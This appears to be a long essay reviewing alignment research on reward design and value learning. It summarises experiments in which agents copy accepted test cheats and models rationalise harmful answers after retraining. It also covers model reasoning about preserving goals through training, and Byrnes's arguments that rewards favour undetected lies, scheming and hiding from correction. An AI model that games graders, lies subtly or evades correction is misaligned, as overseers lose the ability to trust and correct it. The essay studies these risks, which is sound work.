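Unlike a person's habits, the agents' cheating depended heavily on what they could currently see. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

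The models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce a model that copies cheats, although we can't tell from the experiments which part of Claude's training made the difference.

### When a new reward conflicts with learned principles

After teaching their models the constitution, Khursheed and colleagues trained them to break it by rewarding helpful answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The share of such requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% in 60 rounds of training. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 rounds they were about as harmful as the original.

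The principles did affect the models' reasoning. For the models with a constitution, the reasoning before 92% of harmful answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv (an improvised knife) was only a small weapon. For the original model, the figure was 34%, and its reasoning often contained no justification.

This looks very much like human rationalisation, in which someone who wants to keep both a principle and a forbidden pleasure finds an exception. It might also have a simpler cause. The earlier training had rewarded answers that followed the constitution, so the models had learned to discuss the rules before answering. The new reward then reinforced whatever discussion ended in a harmful answer. Under either explanation, the written reasons didn't stop the new reward from changing the models' behaviour.

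### What models can report about themselves

Like people, some models can report some of their own tendencies, including ones nobody has described to them. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first step than before it or after the second.

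A model that can report one trained habit may be unable to report another. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reliably produced this ability with a very small change to a model, but found that it was specific to particular kinds of task.

A model's stated beliefs can also fail to predict how later training will affect it. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. If the view had worked like permission to cheat, learning to cheat should have done little further harm. Instead, these models became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without training on the documents. Their overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate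 runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

Researchers can check a model's reports against its internal activity, which is much harder with a person. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues describe a monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

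### Reasoning about future training

People couldn't take natural selection into account until someone discovered it, but a language model has already read about reinforcement learning before its own begins. While reviewing routine tests for Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally used such knowledge, reasoning that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. The tests hadn't mentioned training, and the researchers hadn't tried to prompt such thoughts.

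The woman who refuses cocaine reasons in a similar way when she worries that addiction would stop her looking after her daughter. Both judge a possible change in their motives by their current motives. This would be odd for an agent that pursued only immediate reward, yet Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. A model that already predicts what a grader will reward needs only one more step to predict how the reward will affect it.

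GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it thought its developers shared. A model with goals its developers didn't share could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training wouldn't change those goals, and then pursue them after release. Højmark and Newman therefore want developers to look for such reasoning throughout training and publish what they find, since tests of the finished model might come too late.

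## Building AI with human-like social rewards

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If its programmers had swapped the two numbers, it would have become very good at losing. Byrnes uses this example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) to show that a tiny part of an agent's code can determine what the agent does. Yet he thinks a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably has only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

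Choosing a reward function is easy for a board game but much harder for an agent that will look after someone's health for years, because nobody knows how to score that care.

### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI trained on human writing and human judgements will struggle to get far beyond what people already know. For example, if an expert judges cake recipes before anyone has baked them, an agent that learns from her approval can't discover a recipe that is better than she realises. Silver and Sutton would instead base the agent's reward on how someone says the cake tasted after eating it.

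"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses the term *grounded rewards* for reward signals that come from the environment, such as exam results, profits, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels. Agents that learn from their environment can also get far more training examples than people could provide. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

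An agent that maximised a single signal, such as a step count, would be no use to someone who wanted to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest making the reward function itself a neural network, which takes in the user's request and combines whichever signals are relevant. If she asks to get fitter, a simplified version might be

r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × hours of sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate

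The agent learns from r, while a second learning process adjusts the weights based on how satisfied the user says she is. If she complains of exhaustion, the second process lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep. The agent could then learn a lot on its own, guided by only a little feedback from her.

Silver and Sutton think this could also prevent a well-known hypothetical disaster, in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. People would show concern long before that, and the system would change its reward function in response. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

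### Byrnes's snake pit

Byrnes answered the same month in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably learn mainly from experience, but he thinks this plan would make them indifferent to whether people live or die. An agent rewarded for a user's steps could attach her fitness tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force her to exercise and prevent her from turning the agent off. An agent rewarded for her Spanish exam results in five years could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner.

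Including the user's satisfaction in the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could threaten or manipulate her into saying she was satisfied. Byrnes imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable weights and calls the set of possible settings a "snake pit". Adjusting the weights helps only if at least one setting is safe. In the formula above, the paint shaker raises the agent's reward whenever the weight on steps is positive.

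Silver and Sutton could reply that someone would notice the paint shaker and correct the reward. Engineers already fix failures this way. For example, when an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect points by spinning in circles instead of finishing the race, its programmers could have changed how it scored points. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time, but he thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. Rewarding the agent only for the next hour's results would discourage such plans, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

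Byrnes's examples show that simple signals are easy to exploit, but not that every reward function such a network could represent is dangerous. He invites anyone who disagrees to write down a reward function so that he can explain how an agent would game it. The challenge is reasonable because Silver and Sutton offer only a sketch.

### Lying and getting caught

Suppose an engineer decides to punish an agent for lying. If the reward function depends only on what the agent visibly does, it can punish only the lies that somebody detects. Byrnes points out that "punish lying" and "punish getting caught lying" then produce exactly the same signal.

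Suppose each lie adds 0.5 to the agent's reward and each detection subtracts 1. Clumsy lies, which the engineer catches 90% of the time, bring an average reward of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Subtle lies, which she catches 10% of the time, bring 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Telling the truth brings 0. The agent therefore does best by telling only subtle lies. With better detection, fewer lies would have a positive average reward, but the agent would still do better by telling those than by telling the truth.

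Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviourist. He expects all behaviourist reward functions to lead eventually to agents that pretend to cooperate while they look for opportunities to take power. He thinks the argument also applies to future language models if they get most of their ability from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

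The invented numbers show which behaviour the reward favours, but an agent won't necessarily learn that behaviour. An agent that has never tried a subtle lie may not find out that such lies are rewarded, just as the woman who refuses cocaine never experiences its reward. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for agents that keep exploring and learning for years, the kind Silver and Sutton hope to build.

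### Rewards that depend on thoughts

People sometimes behave well even when nobody could ever catch them. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button. The button will also destroy a planet of peaceful aliens, so far away that nobody on Earth will ever know. He would refuse, and he thinks this is because his reward function makes the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant in itself, so pressing the button would bring an immediate penalty. An agent with a behaviourist reward function would receive no penalty, because nothing it could observe would change.

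Byrnes therefore wants to find reward functions that respond to what an agent is thinking. He believes human social rewards work this way, with learned predictors interpreting activity in the cortex and inborn circuits responding to those predictors. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he compares the reward function to a mind-reader. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed a rule, Byrnes would expect the robot to learn to want people to notice it following rules. A reward function with access to the robot's thoughts could instead penalise it as soon as it planned to break a rule.

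But a detector of dishonest thoughts can also miss some of them, and the reward then favours ways of thinking that it doesn't detect. The problem of subtle lies could therefore reappear in the agent's thoughts. People already change how they think in a similar way when other people's suffering makes them uncomfortable.

### Sympathy and pride

*Social drives 1* (2025) is Byrnes's fullest account of Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to believe that a friend or someone you admire feels good, and unpleasant to believe that they feel bad. It can make a man drive across town to comfort a friend who is upset, but it can also make him stop answering her calls, since he can end his own discomfort by not thinking about her. He might also persuade himself that she is fine, unimportant, or really an enemy. Byrnes thinks people resist these temptations partly because they enjoy seeing themselves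 as compassionate.

Sympathy Reward depends on how people feel, regardless of what they want. Someone who acted on sympathy alone would have a reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put her into an "experience machine" (an imaginary device that provides constant pleasant experiences) even if she objected. Byrnes expects that a superintelligent AI with only this reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with something that feels pleasure more efficiently.

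He thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from acting like this. A woman who considered drugging her friend would imagine what others would think of her and feel ashamed. She might also take pride in respecting her friends' decisions, even when nobody is watching.

Pride can be about what someone is doing now, whereas sympathy is mostly about how things turn out. This matters for AI because an AI that wanted only for people to end up in control of the world could take over today and hand back power in a century, while one that wanted people to remain in control would have to reject that plan. Byrnes hopes that an AI could care about both outcomes and conduct, as most people do.

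### How the plan could fail

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers what might happen if programmers gave these two rewards to a powerful AI that learned in roughly the way a brain does. He would leave out the related rewards that, in his theory, make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights. He still sees several ways the plan could fail, and he presents two of them as arguments between an imagined optimist and pessimist.

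An AI with human-like social rewards might care about the wrong things. It might have no more sympathy for people than most people have for bacteria, or it might sympathise with teddy bears and spend resources on them that people needed. It could also end up sympathising with other AIs but not with people. In humans, inborn detectors for faces, voices and movement provide a starting point, and culture and experience then shape what each person cares about, which is why some people care about flies and others don't.

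Byrnes would tune an AI's detectors to people rather than animals, and rely on people to want animals treated well. He says most people do want this when they don't have to give anything up for it. This would protect animals only weakly whenever people did have to give something up.

Good behaviour might also depend on a balance of power. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. The pessimist points out that a superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody could detect, so imagining being caught wouldn't deter it. The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about being caught even in lies that wouldn't upset anyone, yet happily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. The optimist concludes that Byrnes must be protecting his view of himself as honest, which doesn't depend on other people's power.

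This is interesting but not very strong evidence, because it comes from one man's introspection, and people are often wrong about where their motives come from. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly humble. But Lee still had to deal with voters and foreign governments, and a superintelligent AI might not.

Byrnes also worries that long-term aims could gradually override principles. An AI that wanted to maximize everyone's pleasure but also to respect social norms might slowly change the norms until they permitted the heroin. The optimist answers that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and object. He adds that a very weak Sympathy Reward would have no effect and a very strong one would outweigh everything else, so some strength in between should be about right.

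The right balance between rewarding an AI for people's pleasure and rewarding it for pride may depend on how powerful the AI is. Suppose the AI scores each plan by taking half the pleasure it causes, then adding the pride or subtracting the shame the AI would feel in carrying it out. Helping people in ordinary ways causes 10 units of pleasure and 5 of pride, for a score of 10. Drugging them causes 100 units of pleasure and 50 of shame, for a score of 0, so the AI helps. If it later invents a drug that causes 1,000 units of pleasure, and the shame stays at 50, drugging people scores 450. The AI now prefers to drug everyone, even though the weights haven't changed. These numbers are invented, and shame might grow with the size of the wrong, but a balance that seemed safe in testing could still fail when the AI gained new abilities.

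### What an AI might take pride in

Pride protects people only if the AI is proud of the right things. Byrnes compares two ways someone might become a proud wine expert. In the "person-first" route, they have friends who admire wine experts. In the "desire-first" route, they love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then want to be like them.

In the seemingly simple person-first route, programmers could choose a person, whom Byrnes calls Hugh, and make the AI want his approval. This has the same problem as lying and getting caught, with Hugh in place of the engineer. Hugh approves of whatever seems honest to him, so the AI would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest.

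Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. He would give the AI an inborn dislike of confusion, hoping it would come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. It would then study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He believes he became scrupulously honest this way himself, and admits that he may like the plan partly because it is familiar. He hates the plan and expects it to fail, but prefers it to any other he has thought of.

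Either way, programmers would have to connect the reward function to the AI's own concepts. They might let it watch many videos of people, then search its network for what represents human happiness and attach a reward to it. Byrnes sees a dilemma in whether to keep updating that link. If programmers keep correcting it with new examples, the AI will eventually meet situations in which the examples are wrong, and learn from those too. If they stop, the AI's concepts will change as it learns more about the world, and the reward may end up attached to something other than human happiness.

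### A caregiver who leaves

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulate what happens when the corrections stop. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid that contains a green square and a few obstacles. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the square, and each move forward carries a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver leaves.

An ordinary learner soon stops going to the square. If the square is four moves away, the trip used to give a net reward of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. Without the caregiver it gives −0.18, so the agent does better by staying where it is.

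Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent a second neural network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, the agent received these predictions as rewards, and it kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. An agent that had practised with one obstacle could also use its predictions to learn to cope with five. In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached its goal, which was possible only if the first agent moved a boulder out of the way. With the extra network, the first agent kept helping after the caregiver left.

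The method failed when the predictor had too little training data. When the predictor was trained on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal rewards went up after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the predictor wrongly scored as good.

These results show that a learner can keep acting on another's values without further rewards if it has learned them accurately. They don't test Byrnes's central worry, because the caregiver could see everything and the agent had no way to deceive it. The predictor also responded to the agent's situation and actions, not to its thoughts. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent would have come to value moving boulders rather than helping if the caregiver had rewarded it for moving the boulder.

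They compare their method to a common way of training language models, in which people rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the model then learns from the predictions. Even if a language model's values persist when rewards stop, as when a caregiver is absent, they may not survive the harder test of new rewards that oppose them. When researchers taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules, it largely stopped following them.

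### Doing without social rewards

Some critics would make AI cautious instead of kind. A reader of Byrnes's notes, drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, proposes an AI that values resources according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is how much it has and α sets how cautious it is. With α at 0.01 per dollar, a certain $500 is worth about 0.993, while a 90% chance of ruling the universe is worth only 0.9. The AI would take the money and cooperate, whatever it wanted the money for.

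Byrnes replies that the same AI would rather tell people what they wanted to hear than give them good advice they might reject. He also doubts that people could keep buying its cooperation once it ran its own businesses, since it would no longer need their money.

A more common objection is that language models already behave fairly well without any of these rewards. Byrnes accepts that they often act as if they cared about approval, but attributes this to pretraining. When a model learns to predict a kind reply, it also becomes more likely to write one. By contrast, someone who sees other people queuing for ice cream learns how to get it, but joins the queue only if they want some or want to fit in. A language model can therefore pick up kind behaviour from people whose social rewards made them kind, without having such rewards itself.

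Turner goes further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He thinks researchers formed their fears by assuming that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward, and then tried to fit those fears to modern neural networks. He regrets spending thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking because of that assumption. If he is right, we can't infer that a model will learn to tell subtle lies just because its reward would favour them.

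Language models may also make it easier to write a good reward function. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that reward hacking will become a serious problem again in future systems, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than in ordinary language. But the code can call a language model to grade an agent against written principles, as some developers already do. Byrnes thinks that adding a learned grader changes the form of reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. The experiments on o3 partly support him, since later copies of the model sided more with the grader.

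Byrnes has concentrated on other kinds of AI because he doesn't expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence. Some of his reasons are out of date. In 2025 he wrote that language models' abilities came overwhelmingly from pretraining, but developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning than they did then. He also wrote that people, unlike language models, could found and run companies. Models now often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. That isn't the same as running a company, but it makes any fixed limit on their abilities look doubtful.

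This progress weakens his case for ignoring language models, though it may support his worries about them. If more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, the behaviour they picked up from human writing could matter less. So far the evidence is mixed. A late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it expected the grader to reward doing so, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 never copied its teammates' cheating. Companies train their models differently, so we can't tell from these results how much reinforcement learning a model can undergo before it stops behaving well.

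The critics' argument that AI can learn kindness from human writing applies less to systems that never train on it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver's new company is scaling up reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. Its agents would have no examples of human kindness to copy, so any concern for people would have to come from their rewards and their experience in training.

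## Whether AI should learn and serve human reward functions

An AI might not need human-like rewards of its own to treat people well, because it could instead learn what people value and help them get it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a plan like this, which *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) summarises in three principles. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from people's choices.

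People value things in several ways. A woman in a bakery might choose cake, enjoy it, think she should eat less of it, and have a brain that rewards sweetness. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin asks whether an AI should serve her reward function, which is what makes sweetness rewarding. One reason to do so is that her reward function contains her most fundamental values, whereas the values she learned from it might have been different if she had grown up somewhere else.

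### Butlin's test

Butlin's test is whether a life that scored highly on a person's reward function would be good for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasure, getting what you want, or a list of goods. Butlin uses such a list as a checklist, which includes pleasure, happiness, the experience of beauty, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities.

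A high-reward life would include plenty of food and little injury or illness. If people can get high social rewards only from real friendships and family relationships, it would include those too, and happiness would presumably follow. Knowledge and achievement seem most likely to be missing, but if curiosity or progress in learning is a primary reward, such a life would also involve acquiring knowledge and skills.

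The assumption about friendship is the weak point. If Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, a flattering chatbot could trigger it without being anyone's friend. A video game with endless levels might similarly provide progress in learning without teaching much worth knowing. An AI whose job was to raise someone's reward would have good reason to look for such substitutes, because they are easier to provide and more reliable than friends.

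### The Experience Machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine an Experience Machine that would give them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. Many philosophers think a life in the machine would not be good, so Butlin is wary of any target that would give such a life a high score.

Human reward functions may respond only to signals in the brain, whatever causes them. Reinforcement learning treats the computation of reward as part of the agent's environment. Andrew Barto has pointed out that the agent in an animal must therefore be something inside the brain that receives signals from other parts of it. An electrode that produced the right signal would then be as rewarding as a friend. One could reply that a reward function scores situations, such as eating when hungry, and that an electrode only interferes with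 the scoring. This reply addresses the electrode but not Nozick's experience machine, which could supply the same sights and sounds as a real friend.

Butlin adds that the answer depends partly on how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same thing, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including one in the machine, but this doesn't follow if pleasure is only one kind of reward.

People's reluctance to enter the experience machine may partly be a preference for the life they already have. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and about half said they would stay. But the woman who pays for a library would still refuse a pill that made her certain the library was safe. An AI that served only her reward function would have no reason to prefer the library to the pill.

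### Working backwards from behaviour

Even if a person had just one reward function and it were a good target, an AI would still have to find it. The best-known method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using it to teach machines skills by example and to discover what a natural system, such as an animal, is trying to maximise.

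They assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Later methods usually allow for random mistakes by assuming that people choose an option *c* with a probability that depends on its utility U:

P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

Here β measures how reliably a person chooses what she prefers. Suppose the woman chooses cake on 88 of 100 visits to the bakery and fruit salad on the other 12. If β is 1, the utility of cake must exceed that of fruit salad by ln(88/12), or about 2. Her choices determine only this difference, so the two utilities could be 2 and 0, or 12 and 10. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the usual remedy of fixing the reward of one option as a reference point.

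The method can be useful without revealing anyone's deepest values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this research, mentions the method's success in predicting how vehicles will move and in guiding self-driving cars through unfamiliar surroundings.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

The calculation above assumed that β was positive. If β were −1, the woman would tend to choose whatever she liked less, and the same 88 slices would mean that she preferred fruit by 2. She might also have no preference and be following a habit. All three explanations predict her choices equally well.

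*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an AI that can already predict what she would do in every situation.

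Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Reversing the sign of her rewards and making the planner minimise them turns the sensible explanation into the perverse one, and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The habit explanation is probably shorter than the sensible one, since it only needs to describe what she does. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, and by how much. For example, it would have to account for the fact that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for something, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

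This part of the argument is less secure than the proof, because simplicity depends on the language used to measure it, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex.

In their more everyday example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, and she calls his bet. Two opposite motives could explain the call. If she wants money, she has probably judged from the cards that she will win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she may have judged from his very confident play that he has the tens.

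In practice we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. That works because we assume she will then do what she wants, and this assumption doesn't come from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and that an AI would need them too.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests one such assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. Under this assumption, a woman is very unlikely to reliably pick what she dislikes, and the decisions she has thought about for longer get more weight. This seems a good start, but it is still an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for, so it doesn't show that we can do without one.

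Sarma and Hay also propose that the AI start by assuming that people have the basic emotional drives of mammals, such as attachment and playfulness. They expect it to need fewer examples if it does. They also hope that it could infer the preferences behind people's stated positions. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, an AI that knew the first liked spices and the second liked noodles could suggest a Thai restaurant. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) similarly proposes inferring some of a person's values from her other values, as well as from her behaviour.

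None of this would necessarily uncover the reward function Butlin has in mind. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward function that best explains a person's choices, which is usually closer to what she wants than to what her brain finds rewarding. Applied to a woman who turns down cocaine, it would assign the drug a negative reward, though her brain might find it intensely rewarding. It would also have assigned watermelon a positive reward for Dickinson on the morning he set out to find some, though his body had already developed an aversion to it.

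### Looking inside the brain

If we could read Alice's thoughts like a computer program, we could check whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but we would still have to know what each part of the program represented. Researchers who look for rewards in the brain face the same difficulty.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes several ways to look for human reward functions. One is to trace the wiring that leads to dopamine neurons, starting with animals such as flies and mice. Songbirds show what this might reveal. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and while it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. Researchers have identified some of the circuits that compute this reward, even though it depends on a learned song.

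Another approach is to calculate rewards from prediction errors. Rearranging the standard formula gives

R = δ + V(S) − γV(S′)

On her second visit to the bakery, the woman valued queuing at 2.6 and the slice at 10, and the prediction error was 5.4. With γ at 0.9, her reward for queuing was 5.4 + 2.6 − 9 = −1. To do this calculation for a real person, researchers would need to measure the person's learned values as well as the prediction error, and the result would mean little if dopamine doesn't signal prediction errors. They also couldn't tell from the −1 whether the woman was bored or had sore feet.

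Mineault and colleagues also suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with brain recordings, which could rule out some explanations that behavioural data alone cannot. But they note that the method works only for small problems, and that human rewards are complicated. Most human experiments use simple gambling tasks, which provide little information about affection or parental care.

Brain data can also be consistent with several explanations. Mineault and colleagues describe a study in which people who spoke only English listened to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain activity equally well, even though the listeners were not translating German.

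Later work has made some progress. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used only the spontaneous behaviour of mice to infer their rewards, which encouragingly tracked the animals' recorded dopamine. However, if dopamine signals prediction errors, matching it isn't the same as finding what the brain rewards. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) treats such signals as noisy constraints on the hidden quantities in a model of learning.

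In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that neuroscientists interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards, but hardly any of them study the reward function itself.

### What else an AI could serve

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any reward function could capture a person's values. Whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier, which a reward based only on the present situation can easily miss. Scoring her options with a single number also assumes that she can always compare them. Suppose she must choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, and adding $100 to one option may not change that, even though it would if she were indifferent.

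They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. An assistant that helps someone for years could instead serve her *considered preferences*, what she would want if she knew more and had thought about it longer. If she orders a cake without knowing it contains nuts she is allergic to, the AI should warn her. Considered preferences also handle the Experience Machine better than rewards do, because someone who understood the machine perfectly could still refuse it.

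But what people want can also change for reasons other than knowing more. Becoming a parent may change a woman's priorities, and so may years of oppression or addiction. An AI then has to decide whether to serve her old priorities or her new ones, and it may be able to influence which ones she ends up with.

Armstrong and Mindermann show why it is dangerous for an AI to act on an uncertain estimate of what someone values. Suppose an AI can leave a woman as she is, which it values at 50, or make her crave something trivial that it can supply endlessly. It is 99% sure that the new craving wouldn't be what she really wants, in which case the change is worth 0. If it values the change at 10,000 in the remaining 1% of cases, the expected value is 100, so it changes her. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even an AI with a fairly accurate view of someone's values could have a reason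 to override them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have an AI follow standards that suit its role, which for an assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant admits when it isn't sure what a user wants. It helps her understand a hard choice without making it for her, and lets her values develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse to help her hurt other people, even though her own reward function might not protect them. They prefer this to telling an AI to do whatever is morally right, because it is much clearer how to put the assistant ideal into practice. Developers already ask people to judge whether a model's answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, which are standards for an assistant rather than anyone's personal tastes.

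Someone still has to set the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all stakeholders to negotiate them. The assistant must also learn what each user wants, so it still has to tell preferences from mistakes. This difficulty should matter less, though, if the assistant asks when in doubt and leaves important decisions to the user.

### Whether evolution discredits our values

If you learned that a pill had caused your belief that baobab trees are native to Australia, you would lose your reason for holding it, though it could still be true (one species does grow there). *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses this example to explain *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which apply the same reasoning to our values. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. If that is why we hold them, perhaps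 we have no good reason to think they are correct.

A debunking argument doesn't seem to work against a liking for cake, because the liking isn't a belief about anything. Values may also resemble etiquette. The rules about forks would have been different if people had had different attitudes, but that doesn't make the rules mistaken. In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street used a debunking argument to support a view of this kind, that moral truths depend on our attitudes.

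Dale and Saad reply that such views still leave some values open to doubt. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, and someone believes it is always wrong to waste food. If she would give up that belief on learning how it evolved, the facts about its evolution are evidence against it.

Debunking arguments may undermine Butlin's test more than they undermine rewards. The test relies on judgements that friendship is good and that life in the Experience Machine is not, and selection could have favoured both. People who cared about real allies and real food would have left more descendants than people content with imaginary ones. Considered preferences are open to the same arguments, because people form them using evolved values.

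Arguments against particular values are more plausible than arguments against all values. For example, one could argue that people rank humans above other animals because of an evolved tendency to favour their own group. But Dale and Saad warn that an AI trained to accept this argument could go too far and also discard the special importance of friends and family.

Dale and Saad think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, because people can correct an AI that has been too slow to change, whereas a powerful AI that wrongly abandoned good values might do irreversible harm. Keeping a capable AI from encountering debunking arguments probably wouldn't work, so they suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. An argument that misled one member would probably fail to convince another.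 As a test, they propose giving three copies of a language model different moral theories and a made-up evolutionary argument that premature death isn't bad, then asking them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. One vote against would be enough to stop it. They acknowledge that the approach suits only decisions that can wait, unlike those made while driving on a motorway.
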